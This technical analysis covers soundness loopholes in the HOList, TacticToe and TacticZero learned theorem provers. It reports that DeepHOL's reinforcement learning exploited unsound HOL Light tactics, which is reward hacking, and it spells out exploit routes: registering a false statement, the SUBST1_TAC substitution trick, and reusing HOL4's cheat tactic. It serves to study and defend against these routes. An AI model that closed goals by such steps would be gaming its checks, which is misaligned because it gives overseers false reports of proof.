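In April 2020, when a forum user wanted to connect a new agent to HOList, Rute advised making sure that the agent "isn't allowed to use `CHEAT_TAC`". DeepHOL closed only 38.9% of theorems, which is good evidence that it could not use the tactic, since a learner with access to it would soon have closed them all. Neither this result nor Rute's warning shows whether the server's parser would accept `CHEAT_TAC` from another client. One can test this by sending the server the goal F with the tactic `CHEAT_TAC` and seeing whether it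 returns an empty list or an error. Either way, a wrapper should forward only the tactics on its own list of permitted names, for the same reason that a checker in HOL4 should list the tags it permits.

### Registration asserts whatever it receives

HOList's developers added registration to save time. Loading all the libraries that a proof might need took HOL Light up to 20 minutes, because it rebuilds them from source and reruns their proofs. A search spread over thousands of workers would pay that cost on every one. HOList therefore loads only the core, which takes seconds, and the client registers the other theorems by sending their statements. It works like this:

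1. The client sends a statement in the typed format, without a proof.
2. The server parses the statement into a HOL Light term.
3. The server calls `mk_thm` on the term and gets back a theorem.
4. The server stores the theorem in its index under a fingerprint, and any later tactic request can cite it.

Polu found the third step in the server's source code, as a call to `Drule.mk_thm`, and guessed that this function was a wrapper around `ASSUME`. But `ASSUME` behaves differently, because applying it to F returns F ⊢ F, which is valid. If registration worked that way, every theorem proved from a registered premise would keep that premise as a hypothesis, so a checker could see what the proof had assumed.

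Harrison (2013), in *drule.ml*, defines `mk_thm` differently. The function folds the requested hypotheses into the conclusion as implications, passes the result to `new_axiom`, and then uses `ASSUME` to move the hypotheses back to the left of the turnstile. For example, to produce p ⊢ c, it asserts ⊢ p ⇒ c as an axiom, uses `ASSUME` to get p ⊢ p, and combines the two by modus ponens. If the caller requests no hypotheses, `ASSUME` never runs and `mk_thm` returns the new axiom unchanged, so registering F produces ⊢ F. Rute's guess that registration added an axiom in the manner of `CHEAT_TAC` was much closer, since `CHEAT_TAC` also calls `mk_thm`.

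HOList's developers confirmed that the server does not check whether a statement is true. Rabe wrote that "you can even register terms that are not true" and that users of the interface are responsible for soundness. Loos gave the extreme example of a client that registers "False" and can then prove anything, and said that HOList's separate proof checker should reject the result. An update in February 2020 made the server refuse statements with hypotheses, which had caused a different problem. The update does not stop a client from registering ⊢ F, which has no hypotheses.

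The server has no practical way to check the statements, since a registration request contains no proof and rerunning the library's proofs would bring back the 20-minute wait. The justification for a registered theorem is that an earlier HOL Light session proved it. HOL4 treats theorems loaded from disk in much the same way, but it tags them `DISK_THM`, whereas HOList does not mark registered theorems to distinguish them from proved ones.

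A client can register the wrong theorem by accident. In January 2020, Polu's replays kept failing with the message that no theorem existed with a given number, although the server had just accepted that theorem and returned its number. Polu's program had mishandled escaped characters, so the server received and asserted a slightly different expression. The server indexed this expression under a number computed from it, its fingerprint, but returned the number in Polu's request. The February update made the server return the number it computed, so a client can now compare it with the number it sent and notice the discrepancy. The error was only a nuisance in this case, but a bug in transmission can create an axiom that nobody proved or intended.

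### What registration does to the axiom list

Checking that `axioms()` returns only the three standard axioms works in an ordinary session, but each registration on a HOList server adds an entry to the list. Registering the 16,623 theorems of the complex corpus brings the list to at least 16,626 entries, and adding flyspeck brings it to more than 27,000. The check then fails on every server, even when nothing has gone wrong.

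The entries also don't show where they came from. Harrison (2013) defines the list in the kernel source, *thm.ml*, as a plain list of theorems, with no field for the caller or the purpose. A false statement from an agent, a library theorem from the client's setup code, and a goal closed with `CHEAT_TAC` all appear in the same form. The client can't inspect the list without a change to the server, because none of the three requests in Rute's documentation returns it.

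That change would allow a more useful audit, in which the auditor compares every entry with the three standard axioms and the benchmark's theorem database, and rejects the session if any entry appears in neither. This would catch ⊢ F and the garbled statements from Polu's replays. It would not show which entries a particular proof had used, because HOL Light's theorems have no tags. It would also miss a prover that cited the theorem it was supposed to prove, since that theorem is in the database and belongs on the list.

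### Who may call registration

In DeepHOL, Python setup code registers the library before the search begins. The network can choose only among the registered theorems, all of which HOL Light users have proved. The server would also accept false statements, but this does no harm as long as the network cannot make the registration call and the setup code sends the right library.

Nothing on the server enforces this arrangement. `ApplyTactic` and `RegisterTheorem` belong to the same service, and any program that can connect to the server can use both. The danger arises when someone builds a new wrapper and exposes the whole service to an agent. Suppose the agent has to prove some goal g, which may be false:

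1. The agent registers F, and the server returns a fingerprint for the new theorem ⊢ F.
2. The agent applies `MP_TAC` to g with that theorem as its argument. This tactic puts a theorem in front of the goal as a premise, so the new goal is F ⇒ g.
3. The agent applies `SIMP_TAC [ ]`. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the formula simplifies to "true" and the server returns an empty list.

The agent receives its reward. ⊢ F remains available until someone restarts the server, so the same two tactics work on every later goal without another registration. Adding the `VALID` check to the server would not prevent this, because the check does not catch unproved assertions. Training would favor this route because it is far shorter than most proofs.

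An agent might have a legitimate use for registration, since mathematicians often prove a lemma first and then apply it. A wrapper can allow this by letting the agent propose a lemma, setting it as a separate goal, and calling `RegisterTheorem` itself only after the agent has proved it.

The stateless design creates a similar risk in `ApplyTactic`. The client supplies the goal with each request, so an agent that could write the whole request might send ∀x. x = x in place of its assigned goal and get back an empty list. The wrapper therefore has to store the goals as well. In April 2020, Rute sketched such a design for a user who wanted to give HOList the standard interface of a reinforcement-learning environment. The environment stores the search tree, and the agent sends only a node number, a tactic, and the fingerprints of some premises. The agent therefore never writes a goal or a statement,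 although Rute's aim was to fit tree search into the interface, not to prevent cheating.

These details still matter to anyone who reuses HOList. The later research platform BAIT runs code based on the original prover, and its documentation page *HOList Evaluation* instructs users to start the HOList container.

### Premise order and circular proofs

A proof can be worthless even if all its premises are true, because it can be circular. Suppose a library proves by induction that n < 2ⁿ for every whole number n, then derives the equivalent theorem n + 1 ≤ 2ⁿ. If both theorems are on the server, a prover that has to prove the first can cite the second and finish almost immediately, without induction. But the library's proof of the second depends on the first, so the two proofs together establish nothing. The prover could also cite the goal itself by its fingerprint, which is an even shorter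 circular proof.

HOL Light normally rules out circular proofs without any special check, since a user cannot cite a theorem before it exists. Registration removes that safeguard because it makes all the theorems available at once. Bansal and colleagues restored it by publishing the theorems of the three corpora as a single list, in the order humans proved them, and letting a prover use only premises that come before its goal. Any proof traced back through its premises must then end at the definitions and the three standard axioms. The rule also makes the benchmark fair, because the prover has the same theorems available as the human author had.

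The search program has to apply this rule, because a tactic request doesn't give the goal's position in the library. DeepHOL does so by scoring only the premises in scope for the theorem it is trying to prove. If a wrapper offered every registered theorem for every goal, the prover would look much stronger than it was, and no false statement would appear on the axiom list.

Ordering the premises does not prevent circular proofs of the core theorems, because the tactics themselves depend on those theorems. HOL Light's rewriting tactics, for example, replace x = x with "true" by using a stored theorem that the two are equivalent. A prover asked to prove that theorem could call `REWRITE_TAC` with no premises, and the tactic would close the goal by applying the theorem to itself. No rule about arguments could detect this, because the call has none. Loos gave this kind of circularity as the reason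 for validating and testing on the complex corpus alone, which reduces the validation set from 3,666 theorems to 3,225.

Core theorems remained in the training set, so the training loop could reward a circular proof of a core theorem. The harm is probably small, because the theorem would still be true and the example might teach the network which tactic suits which kind of goal. Such proofs cannot have directly raised the 38.9% figure, because none of the theorems used to calculate it come from the core.

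## The unsound steps that HOList's reinforcement learning exploited

DeepHOL could not call `mk_thm`, write a formula or register a premise, but it still found a way to close goals without proving them. Christian Szegedy reported this on 16 February 2020 in the public forum discussion of HOList. Some of HOL Light's tactics are unsound when a premise has hypotheses, and he wrote that in the team's first reinforcement-learning experiments the system "managed to figure out and utilize those unsound operations". The developers then removed all theorems with hypotheses from the library that the prover could cite.

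Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a learner earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Here the designers wanted proofs, but they rewarded the learner for reaching an empty list of subgoals.

The evidence for the episode is thin, because it rests on one developer's recollection and the team published no counts or logs. Szegedy did not say when the experiments took place, how many proofs were affected, which tactics the system used or how anyone noticed. The original HOList paper does not mention the episode, and neither does *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019), which describes the team's later training runs. Still, there is little reason to doubt the report, because Szegedy was admitting a fault in the team's own system, and ten days earlier Stanislas Polu had used a fault of the same kind to prove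 a falsehood on the public version of the server.

### How SUBST1_TAC swaps a goal for an easier one

The tactic in Polu's case was `SUBST1_TAC`, which takes an equation u = v as its premise and replaces u with v throughout the goal. According to HOL Light's manual page *SUBST1_TAC*, the premise's hypotheses are not added to the new goal and appear only later, in the theorem that the justification function returns. The page warns that the step is invalid if any of those hypotheses is missing from the goal's assumptions.

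The shortest example uses the goal F, with no assumptions, and the premise F = T ⊢ F = T. It is an illustration, not a record of what Polu or the learner did:

1. The client registers the premise. This was possible until February 2020, when the server still accepted statements with hypotheses.
2. The client applies `SUBST1_TAC` to the goal F with this premise. The tactic replaces F with T, and the server returns the single subgoal T.
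3. The client applies `SIMP_TAC [ ]` to T, which is trivially true. The server returns an empty list.

A search program would now record F as proved. When the justification functions are run, the one from `SIMP_TAC` returns ⊢ T. The one from `SUBST1_TAC` reverses the premise to get F = T ⊢ T = F, then combines this with ⊢ T to get F = T ⊢ F. This theorem is correct, since it means only that falsehood would hold if falsehood and truth were equal. But the goal called for ⊢ F, which the kernel never produces.

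Every theorem in this example is sound, including the premise, which is an instance of p ⊢ p, so the trick is harder to spot than registering ⊢ F. It adds only the tautology (F = T) ⇒ (F = T) to HOL Light's axiom list, so an auditor who searched the list for false axioms would find none. The fault is that the final theorem does not match the goal, and the `VALID` check tests for this match.

The same two tactics would close any goal g, given the premise g = T ⊢ g = T. DeepHOL could not construct that premise and had to find a suitable one in its library. Szegedy did not say which theorems with hypotheses the early library contained, but the logs of human proofs suggest what was available. Jason Rute traced some of the theorems in those logs to `TAUT`, a HOL Light procedure that proves propositional tautologies and generates theorems such as c = T ⊢ c = T along the way. `SUBST1_TAC` does not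 adapt a premise's variables to the goal, so this theorem would help only with a goal that contained the same Boolean variable c.

The network would also have had difficulty learning which uses were legitimate, because the version of DeepHOL that Bansal and colleagues first described dropped a goal's assumptions before passing the goal to the network. Substituting T for c is valid if c = T is among the assumptions and invalid otherwise. The network would have received the same goal in both cases, and the search would have rewarded the substitution in both.

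### Polu's proof of false

On 6 February 2020, Polu announced a proof of false on the public HOList server, using only registration and tactic requests, and asked how users could guard against it. Polu blamed `SUBST1_TAC` for returning a wrong goal or "failing to fail properly".

Rute first guessed that HOL Light had added the premise's hypothesis to the new goal and that HOList had lost it on the way back to the client. Polu tested this in ordinary HOL Light, using the goal p ⇒ q and the premise p = T ⊢ p = T. The interactive command `e` rejected the substitution with the message "Invalid tactic". Polu then changed the goal to (p = T) ⇒ (p ⇒ q) and used `DISCH_TAC` to move p = T into the assumptions. After that, `e` accepted the same substitution and returned T ⇒ q, with p = T still listed as an assumption.

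Polu concluded that the tactic was running in HOList where it ought to fail, but `SUBST1_TAC` doesn't fail on such a premise in ordinary HOL Light either. The manual lists only one condition that makes it fail, a premise that is not an equation. In ordinary HOL Light, the `VALID` check in `e` rejects the step. When Melville (2018), in *Failure with REWRITE_TAC and UNDISCH on conjunctions*, asked the HOL mailing list about a similar error, the reply was that "strictly speaking this is not REWRITE_TAC failing but e". HOList's server evidently ran tactics without `VALID`, so the proof of false could work without the server altering `SUBST1_TAC` or losing a hypothesis.

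The developers' replies suggest that some of the team knew about the problem and others did not. Sarah Loos was surprised that HOList did not return the same error as HOL Light. Markus Rabe had thought that premises with hypotheses always caused some kind of error, and called the issue serious enough to justify an update. But Szegedy wrote that the team had "known for a long time" that such premises gave unsound results.

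Loos described two existing safeguards. First, the published theorem database contained no theorems with hypotheses. The server did not enforce this convention and the documentation barely mentioned it, so it protected only those who used the database unmodified. Second, the team's proof checker confirms that the final theorem has no hypotheses and has the right conclusion. The test for hypotheses is essential because `prove` would return F = T ⊢ F without an error.

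Polu asked whether HOList could be used only with premises from the published database. That was a fair description for anyone who relied on the server's answers without rechecking them.

### The update of 15 February

The team announced an update on 13 February and released it two days later. The server no longer registers statements that have hypotheses. The update also corrected the fingerprints for goals with assumptions and added some experimental support for forward reasoning.

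This repair works for `SUBST1_TAC` because the unwanted hypothesis in F = T ⊢ F came from the premise. If the premise has no hypotheses, the justification function has none to add. The same reasoning covers rewriting and other tactics that take their premises from the library. It does not cover every way a tactic can be invalid, since a justification function might also raise an exception or return a theorem with the wrong conclusion.

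Polu asked whether the update fixed all the inconsistencies in the interface. Szegedy offered evidence from training runs but no proof, and conceded that individual backward steps were hard to check in the current setup. The team could fully trust only complete proofs that had gone through the checker.

Szegedy also listed four other ways to handle hypotheses:

1. **Make every tactic sound when a premise has hypotheses.** This would let clients use such premises freely. Szegedy expected it to take a great deal of work, because the team did not know all the possible causes of unsoundness in each tactic.
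2. **Allow such theorems in forward rules only.** The kernel checks forward steps as they happen, so a client could safely build and register theorems with hypotheses, but no tactic could cite them. This would not bring back steps that give such a theorem to `SUBST1_TAC`. It would also require forward reasoning in both DeepHOL and the proof checker, neither of which supported it properly.
3. **Turn the hypotheses into implications at registration.** The server would store p = T ⊢ p = T as ⊢ (p = T) ⇒ (p = T). This is simple and sound, but it changes what a tactic can do with the premise. `SUBST1_TAC` would fail, because its premise would no longer be an equation.
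4. **Prove at every step that the new goals imply the old one.** This would catch an invalid step whatever its cause. The price is additional computation on every successful tactic application, including the many in branches that the search later abandons.

The fourth option looks the most attractive, and HOL Light already has most of what it requires, since the server could wrap each tactic in `VALID`. Nobody in the discussion estimated how much this would slow the search. The slowdown could matter at HOList's scale, since Bansal and colleagues gave each tactic only half a second in the later training runs. But checking the steps of each finished proof, before it became a training example, would have taken much less compute than checking throughout the search.

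Szegedy preferred to put the effort into forward reasoning because he thought theorems with hypotheses were mainly useful there. Until that work was complete, the team would "err on the conservative side".

### The cost to anyone replaying human proofs

Polu wanted to train models on the recorded steps of human proofs, and those steps routinely cite theorems with hypotheses. Shortly before finding the proof of false, Polu had counted 86,747 theorems that served as premises in the human logs but appeared neither in the theorem database nor as proved results. Of these, 56,726 had the form t ⊢ t, and the updated server rejects them all because each has a hypothesis. Loos estimated that about 45% of the premises in the human training steps came from the assumption list of the current goal.

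Rute thought the restriction reasonable and could not recall any human-written HOL Light proofs that used such premises, except perhaps at the lowest level, just above the kernel. Many of the premises of this kind in the logs were by-products of `TAUT`, and HOL Light's first-order prover could prove those tautologies instantly.

But some came from a common style of proof, which the manual's example for `SUBST1_TAC` illustrates. The goal is `p x`, with the assumptions `1 = x` and `p 1`. In a single command, the user takes `1 = x` out of the assumptions, reverses it to `x = 1`, and gives it to `SUBST1_TAC`. The goal becomes `p 1`, and the only assumption left is `p 1`. This command is valid because the theorem it leads to depends on `1 = x`, which was among the assumptions when the command began.

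HOList's logs record each command of this type as two entries. The first is `RAW_POP_TAC`, an operation Loos had added, which removes the assumption from the goal. The second applies `SUBST1_TAC` with that assumption as its premise. The second entry is invalid on its own, because its goal no longer contains 1 = x. Polu had noticed such steps in the logs and warned that repairing `SUBST1_TAC` might make them unusable.

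Polu asked that any proof found through the interface be sound and that the human logs be as replayable as possible. With the logs in this form, the two aims conflict, because a server that handles each request separately has no record that an earlier goal contained the missing assumption. Any check that blocks the proof of false must also block the second half of a split command. Adding `VALID` would not have made these entries replayable.

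Loos pointed out that removing an assumption and using it amounts to using it first and discarding it afterwards. If the log recorded the steps in that order, applying `SUBST1_TAC` while 1 = x was still in the goal and only then calling `RAW_POP_TAC`, both steps would be valid and would pass the check. The February update is stricter than soundness requires. It blocks even this reordered version, because the client can't register 1 = x ⊢ x = 1, and it also blocks Polu's legitimate substitution in (p = T) ⇒ (p ⇒ q), which ordinary HOL Light accepts.

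The developers accepted this limitation because they did not need the logs to replay. Loos described the roughly 20,000 human proofs as training data from which a network could learn what makes a premise useful, even if it could never cite that premise. The team's later results support this view, and suggest that replaying human steps was a minor concern for a team with the resources for reinforcement learning. A prover that Bansal and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without any human proofs closed 56.3% of the validation theorems. Adding human proofs to the same training raised this to 59.9%, while the best network trained only to imitate human proofs closed 49.95%.

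Few outside researchers had those resources. Polu wrote on 16 February that the changes made HOList "quite specialized towards RL approaches", and that a large fraction of the steps predicted by a model trained on the human logs would now fail. Polu was considering prioritizing other systems. The server had to stop accepting invalid steps, but the chosen repair mainly hurt people who worked from the human data.

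### What the later training runs show

Szegedy reported that after the theorems with hypotheses were removed, none of the team's reinforcement-learning runs produced an unsound proof, although they had used "many thousand CPU years". He called this a very strong indication that the system was sound in its current setup.

The amount of search was large. Bansal and colleagues estimated that one full training run took over 25 CPU years, with up to 2,000 provers working for five days. A thousand CPU years is equivalent to about 40 such runs, so "many thousand" CPU years suggests the equivalent of hundreds of runs.

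Training also amplifies any trick that works on many goals, so even an occasional check would probably find one. The success rates also suggest that no easy shortcut worked on most goals, since such a shortcut would have produced plenty of proofs to learn from. One run in the later paper, which started without human proofs and had no help in exploring new premises, found too few proofs to learn from and stalled at 7.0% of the validation theorems.

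This evidence is much weaker against an exploit that works on only a few goals. Szegedy wrote that the team ran the proof checker "rarely as it adds extra complexity", and did not say how many proofs the team had checked. The chance of catching an unsound proof depends on that number, not on how many CPU years the system spent searching for proofs. If a random sample of n proofs contains no unsound ones, the true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no unsound proofs would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to 1%. One training run in the original HOList paper closed 5,679 theorems, so a 1% rate would mean more than 50 unsound proofs in that run.

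Without a check, an unsound proof would also go unnoticed, because the training goals are all theorems that humans have already proved. If a prover closes one of them by an invalid step, the log shows a true statement marked as proved, as it would for a valid proof. Polu's result was alarming because the goal was false, and the training runs never attempted a false goal.

It is also unclear why some proofs failed the checker. In March 2020, Rute wrote that a small percentage of the proofs found in HOList did not work in HOL Light, without knowing whether the cause was unsoundness or something more mundane, such as a time limit. Szegedy later attributed the rare failures to inconsistencies between HOL Light's interactive and batch modes. That may well be right, but an invalid step would also make a check fail, and the HOList team published no breakdown of the failures by cause.

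Other users had less protection than the team. That same March, a researcher trying to train a new agent could not build the proof checker from the published files, and reasoned that training did not need it because HOList would not let an agent produce a false proof. Rute agreed that the checker was unnecessary for getting started. Skipping the checker is safe enough for a first experiment with the published premises and tactics, but Szegedy's assurance covers only that setup. An agent with more tactics, or with the new forward rules, could reach steps that the team's training runs never tried.

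As a simple precaution, the developers could mix false goals, such as F and the negations of library theorems, into the training set and give no reward for closing them. If the prover closed one, they would know that some step was unsound without running the checker. This would not detect every exploit, since some may work only on true goals, but it would have caught the trick with F = T.

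## TacticToe and TacticZero: learned provers in HOL4

TacticToe, the HOL4 prover of Gauthier and colleagues, collects tactics from proofs that people have written, stores them as Standard ML code, and reuses them on new goals. HOList's developers, by contrast, chose their prover's 41 tactics themselves. Because HOL4 users can write `cheat` in their proofs, TacticToe might copy that tactic too.

### Recording human tactics

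A HOL4 theory comes from a script file, which is a Standard ML program that makes definitions and proves theorems. To explain the recorder, Gauthier and colleagues use a theorem about applying a function to every member of two joined lists. The human proof is:

```
STRIP_TAC THEN LIST_INDUCT_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC [MAP, APPEND]
```

`THEN` applies the tactic on its right to every subgoal that the tactic on its left leaves. The recorder splits the proof at each `THEN` and gets three tactics. It then rewrites their code so that it will run in any other theory. `LIST_INDUCT_TAC` exists only in this file, so the recorder replaces the name with its definition. It adds module names to the other two tactics and turns the names of theorems into database lookups. The last tactic becomes:

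```
Rewrite.ASM_REWRITE_TAC [DB.fetch "list" "MAP", DB.fetch "list" "APPEND"]
```

Finally, the recorder wraps each tactic in a function that writes the tactic's code and the current goal to disk before running the tactic. Rebuilding the HOL4 library with these wrapped proofs produces a database of goals, each paired with a tactic that a person used on it. In the example in HOL4's documentation for *ttt*, the command that runs TacticToe, the program loads 12,126 tactics.

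### Prediction and search

TacticToe chooses tactics by the nearest-neighbour method. It finds the recorded goals that most resemble the new goal and tries their tactics first. To compare two goals, it lists each goal's features, such as constants, types and subterms, and adds up w(f)⁶ over every feature f they share. The weight w(f) is higher for rarer features, and the sixth power makes one unusual shared constant count for more than many common ones.

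A recorded tactic often includes theorems that are useless for the new goal. TacticToe can therefore replace a tactic's list of theorems with 16 that resemble the goal. In tuning runs on 273 theorems, this raised the number proved from 156 to 199, more than any other technique did.

TacticToe uses Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, it follows the highest-scoring branch down from the original goal, applies the next untried tactic to an open goal, and updates its estimates of whether the goals along that path are provable. A branch scores well if its goals look provable or if the search has rarely visited it. Each tactic runs for at most 0.05 seconds. On every goal, TacticToe first tries Metis, HOL4's built-in prover for first-order logic.

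With 60 seconds per theorem on a single processor, TacticToe proved 4,760 of 7,164 theorems from HOL4's standard library, or 66.4%. E prover, an automated prover for first-order logic, proved 34.5%. Together they proved 69.0%, with E prover adding only 186 theorems to TacticToe's total. Gauthier and colleagues had tested an earlier version of TacticToe with a five-second limit, and it proved 39% of 7,902 theorems.

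TacticToe attempted each theorem during a rebuild of the library, just before HOL4 processed the human proof, so it could not cite the theorem itself or anything that came later. Unlike HOList, it therefore needed no separate rule about premise order.

### No documented filter for cheats

Neither TacticToe paper mentions `cheat` or oracle tags, although both describe the recorder in detail. The recorder in the earlier version checks that the rewritten code leaves the same subgoals as the original tactic. `cheat` would pass this check because it leaves no subgoals, whether original or rewritten.

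The papers and HOL4's interface documentation do not show whether TacticToe filters out `cheat`. The recorder's interface, *Structure tttRecord*, lists functions for rewriting, wrapping and saving tactics, but none for rejecting them. *Structure tttSetup* has three recording settings, which by their names control `prove` calls, `let` constructions and time. These interfaces give only the names and types of functions, so the code behind `record_tactic` could still discard a cheat. It is also unclear whether TacticToe excludes cheated theorems, since it takes premises from HOL4's theorem database and the papers describe no restriction by tag.

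A user could test this by storing ∀n. n < 2ⁿ with `cheat` as its proof, recording that theory, and then running TacticToe on ∀n. n < 1ⁿ, which is false when n = 1. If TacticToe returns a proof, `cheat` is among the tactics it can use. A failure would be less conclusive, since the search might have run out of time before trying `cheat`.

The risk is probably small for the standard library, whose proofs are meant to be finished. It is greater for someone who records their own half-finished theories, where cheats are normal.

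### What an unfiltered cheat would do

The following hypothetical example is based on an analysis of the published algorithm. Suppose the recorder has saved `cheat` with the goal ∀n. n < 2ⁿ, and TacticToe is trying to prove ∀n. n < 1ⁿ. The two goals share nearly all their features, so `cheat` should be near the top of the list of tactics. TacticToe tries Metis first, which fails.

When the search reaches `cheat`, it has to decide whether the step was "productive", which Gauthier and colleagues define by three conditions:

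1. **The tactic does not fail or time out.** `cheat` never fails, and it does almost no work.
2. **None of the subgoals has appeared earlier on the same branch.** `cheat` leaves no subgoals.
3. **No tactic already tried on this goal left a subset of the same subgoals.** Only an empty list is a subset of an empty list, and a tactic that left one would already have solved the goal.

`cheat` is therefore productive on every open goal. Here it closes the original goal, so the search stops and reports success. If the original goal looked less like the cheated one, `cheat` would rank lower and TacticToe might never try it on that goal, but it could still try it on each subgoal.

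A cheat could also spread through the database while TacticToe was still recording. Many tactics have the same effect on a given goal, so the recorder removes redundant ones in a step that Gauthier and colleagues call orthogonalization. Before it saves a tactic t for a goal g, the recorder compares t with the tactics from the 20 recorded goals most similar to g. Another tactic qualifies if t also leaves every subgoal that it leaves. The recorder then saves either t or a qualifying tactic, whichever already appears most often in the database.

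`cheat` always qualifies because it has no subgoals to compare, though a popular tactic such as `SRW_TAC [] []` can still outrank it because it appears far more often. But under the published definition, a tactic that is new to the database has a count of zero, so a single recorded `cheat` could outrank it. The recorder would then save `cheat` for g in place of the tactic that a person had used, even if that person's proof had no gaps. This also raises the count for `cheat`, which makes it more likely to be selected again.

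### What the finished proof would show

After a successful search, TacticToe assembles the tactics into a HOL4 script and shortens it. One shortening rule replaces `A THEN B` with `B` if the two have the same effect. Any tactic followed by `cheat` has the same effect as `cheat` alone, so an unbranched proof ending in `cheat` would shrink to just `cheat`. This would be obvious to a person reading the script but would not show up in an automated count of successes.

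Running the script again would not expose the cheat either, because the justification function for `cheat` returns exactly the theorem that the goal calls for. All the proofs from the main experiment replayed in HOL4, in 0.37 seconds on average, and `ttt` fails if it cannot reconstruct the proof it finds. This is still better protection than HOList had in routine training, because HOL4 has to run the justification functions and construct a theorem, and so would catch a justification function that raised an exception, for example.

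If a proof relied on `cheat`, the theorem's tag would contain `cheat`. In a later version of the interface, HOL4's *Structure tacticToe*, the function `tactictoe` takes a formula and returns a `thm`, so a calling program can read the tag immediately and compare it with a list of permitted tags.

Searching the script for the word `cheat` can miss cheats that the theorem's tag reveals. A proof such as `METIS_TAC [lemma]` looks normal even if somebody used `cheat` to prove the lemma. A proof might also use a tactic that is defined in another module and calls `cheat`. The recorder adds the module's name to such a tactic but does not unfold its definition, so the word never appears in the script.

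The recorder could also use tags. Whenever a human tactic left no subgoals, it could apply the justification function to the empty list and not save the tactic if the resulting theorem's tag contained `cheat`. This check adds very little overhead and needs no list of suspicious names.

The published results suggest that cheats were not widespread in the database. If they had been, TacticToe would have proved almost everything in the affected theories. Gauthier and colleagues report separate success rates for eight theories, ranging from 31.3% for measure theory to 82.0% for finite maps. These rates would not reveal a few isolated cheats.

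### TacticZero's nine tactics

Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, dispensed with human proofs. Their prover learns by reinforcement, starting from the statements of theorems and a fixed set of nine HOL4 tactics:

| Tactics | Argument | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| `drule`, `irule` | One theorem | Reason forwards from an assumption, or backwards from the goal |
| `simp`, `fs`, `rw` | A list of theorems | Simplify the goal or its assumptions |
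| `metis_tac` | A list of theorems | Call Metis |
| `Induct_on` | One term | Start a proof by induction |
| `eq_tac`, `strip_tac` | None | Break up the logical structure of the goal |

TacticZero chooses from theorems that come before the goal in the library and belong to theories mentioned in the goal. The term it gives to `Induct_on` must be a variable in the goal. TacticZero therefore can't call `cheat` or write its own formula. A person can also check all nine of its tactics in a minute, which is hardly possible with TacticToe's thousands of recorded tactics.

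TacticZero also learns how to search. It keeps a list of "fringes", each a set of goals whose proofs would together prove the original theorem. Applying a tactic adds a new fringe in which the subgoals replace the goal, and the older fringes remain so that the search can return to them. The attempt succeeds when some fringe is empty. As in HOList, the environment determines success by checking the goals, not a theorem.

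Wu and colleagues collected 1,342 theorems known to be provable with the nine tactics and set aside 268 for testing. TacticZero proved 132 of these with a limit of 10 seconds per theorem. The strongest baseline, which combined E prover with two other external provers, proved 112, and `metis_tac` with no premises proved 13. TacticZero's 49% success rate can't be compared with TacticToe's 66.4% because the two tests used different theorems and time limits.

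### The reward, and what a cheat would earn

TacticZero receives 15 points for proving a theorem, or 5 if it has been proving that theorem more often than average. It loses 5 points for a failed attempt. It also gains 0.1 for a step that produces new subgoals and 0.2 for one that solves a subgoal, and loses 0.1 for a step that achieves nothing. An attempt may last up to 50 steps, and each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1%.

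Wu and colleagues penalized failure partly to discourage the agent from collecting small rewards without finishing a proof. In theory, the penalty is slightly too small to do this. An agent that produced new subgoals on each of the first 49 steps and then failed would gain about 3.9 points after discounting and lose about 3.1. This is unlikely to have been a serious problem, because a completed proof earns much more and repeating the same tactic on a goal soon stops changing anything.

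If `cheat` were added as a tenth tactic, an untrained agent choosing at random would pick it on the first step in about one attempt in ten. Every attempt starts with a single goal, so this step would empty the fringe and earn the full reward. This would happen about 107 times in one pass through the 1,074 training theorems. Successes are otherwise rare early in training, so the agent would learn mostly from uses of `cheat`.

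Using `cheat` on a theorem would not earn TacticZero much more reward than proving it. TacticZero's successful searches took about 12 steps on average, and a reward received on the twelfth step keeps about 90% of its value. The main advantage of `cheat` is that it works on every theorem and so avoids the penalty for failure.

In TacticZero, "replaying" means training the agent again on its past proofs, not running a proof through the kernel again. Wu and colleagues store the agent's successful proofs. When the agent fails on a theorem it has proved before, they take it through one of the five most recent proofs and update the network accordingly. This helps the agent remember a difficult proof that it found by luck. If the stored proof contained an unsound step, replaying would make matters worse by training the agent on that step again.

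Wu and colleagues print several of TacticZero's proofs as HOL4 scripts, but they do not describe a final check that reruns all 132 in HOL4 and examines the resulting theorems. They also do not say whether the environment tests each step with `VALID`, or whether they removed theorems with hypotheses from the premises, as HOList's developers did to stop their prover's exploit. There is no sign that TacticZero found a similar exploit, but all its training goals were provable, so a false proof of one would have looked like any other success.

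### Imitation and exploration

TacticToe gets no reward for closing goals, so its basic design does not push it towards loopholes. It can learn `cheat` only from proofs in which a person used it, and at first it would suggest the tactic only for similar goals. But its search accepts any sequence of tactics that leaves no goals, so once TacticToe has learned `cheat`, the search can use it to close goals without proving them.

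TacticZero cannot learn bad habits from human proofs, because it does not train on them. But if any combination of its tactics and premises closes goals unsoundly, random exploration may find it without an example, and the reward will then make it more common. Cleaning the training data is the most useful precaution for a prover that imitates human proofs, but for one that explores, it is more important to examine every action the environment allows, including combinations that no person would think of trying.

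The two overlap somewhat, because Gauthier and colleagues also tried adding TacticToe's own proofs to its database, a simple form of reinforcement. This raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, and a similar experiment with the earlier version slightly lowered it. If the database had contained an unfiltered `cheat`, however, each false success would have added new goals associated with that tactic.

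### Later systems for HOL4

The survey of learned provers in *BAIT* (Lamont, Norrish and colleagues, 2024) puts both TacticToe and TacticZero in the group that selects from a fixed set of tactics. All the HOL4 and HOL Light systems it lists belong to this group, whereas models that write tactics as text were already common for other proof assistants. Lamont and colleagues also trained TacticZero with different networks for representing formulas and report a large increase in the number of theorems it proved. The increase came from how the prover represents goals and did not require a wider set of actions.

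Dekhil, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Proof Recommendation System for the HOL4 Theorem Prover*, describe a tool that suggests tactics to a person writing a proof. It bases its suggestions on the names of at least three tactics the user has applied and does not use the goal. The combined training data covers 5,136 proofs and 162 distinct tactics. In tests, the tactic from the human proof was among the top seven suggestions 89.8% of the time.

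This tool runs no proofs and is not rewarded for closing goals, so it cannot gain reward by using `cheat`. But its accuracy score measures agreement with human scripts, and if those scripts contained `cheat`, suggesting it in the same place would count as correct. Dekhil and colleagues do not mention removing it, which matters little while a person decides whether to accept each suggestion. However, they hope to extend the tool to generate complete proofs by tree search, and it would then need a filter for `cheat` and a check of the final theorem's tag.

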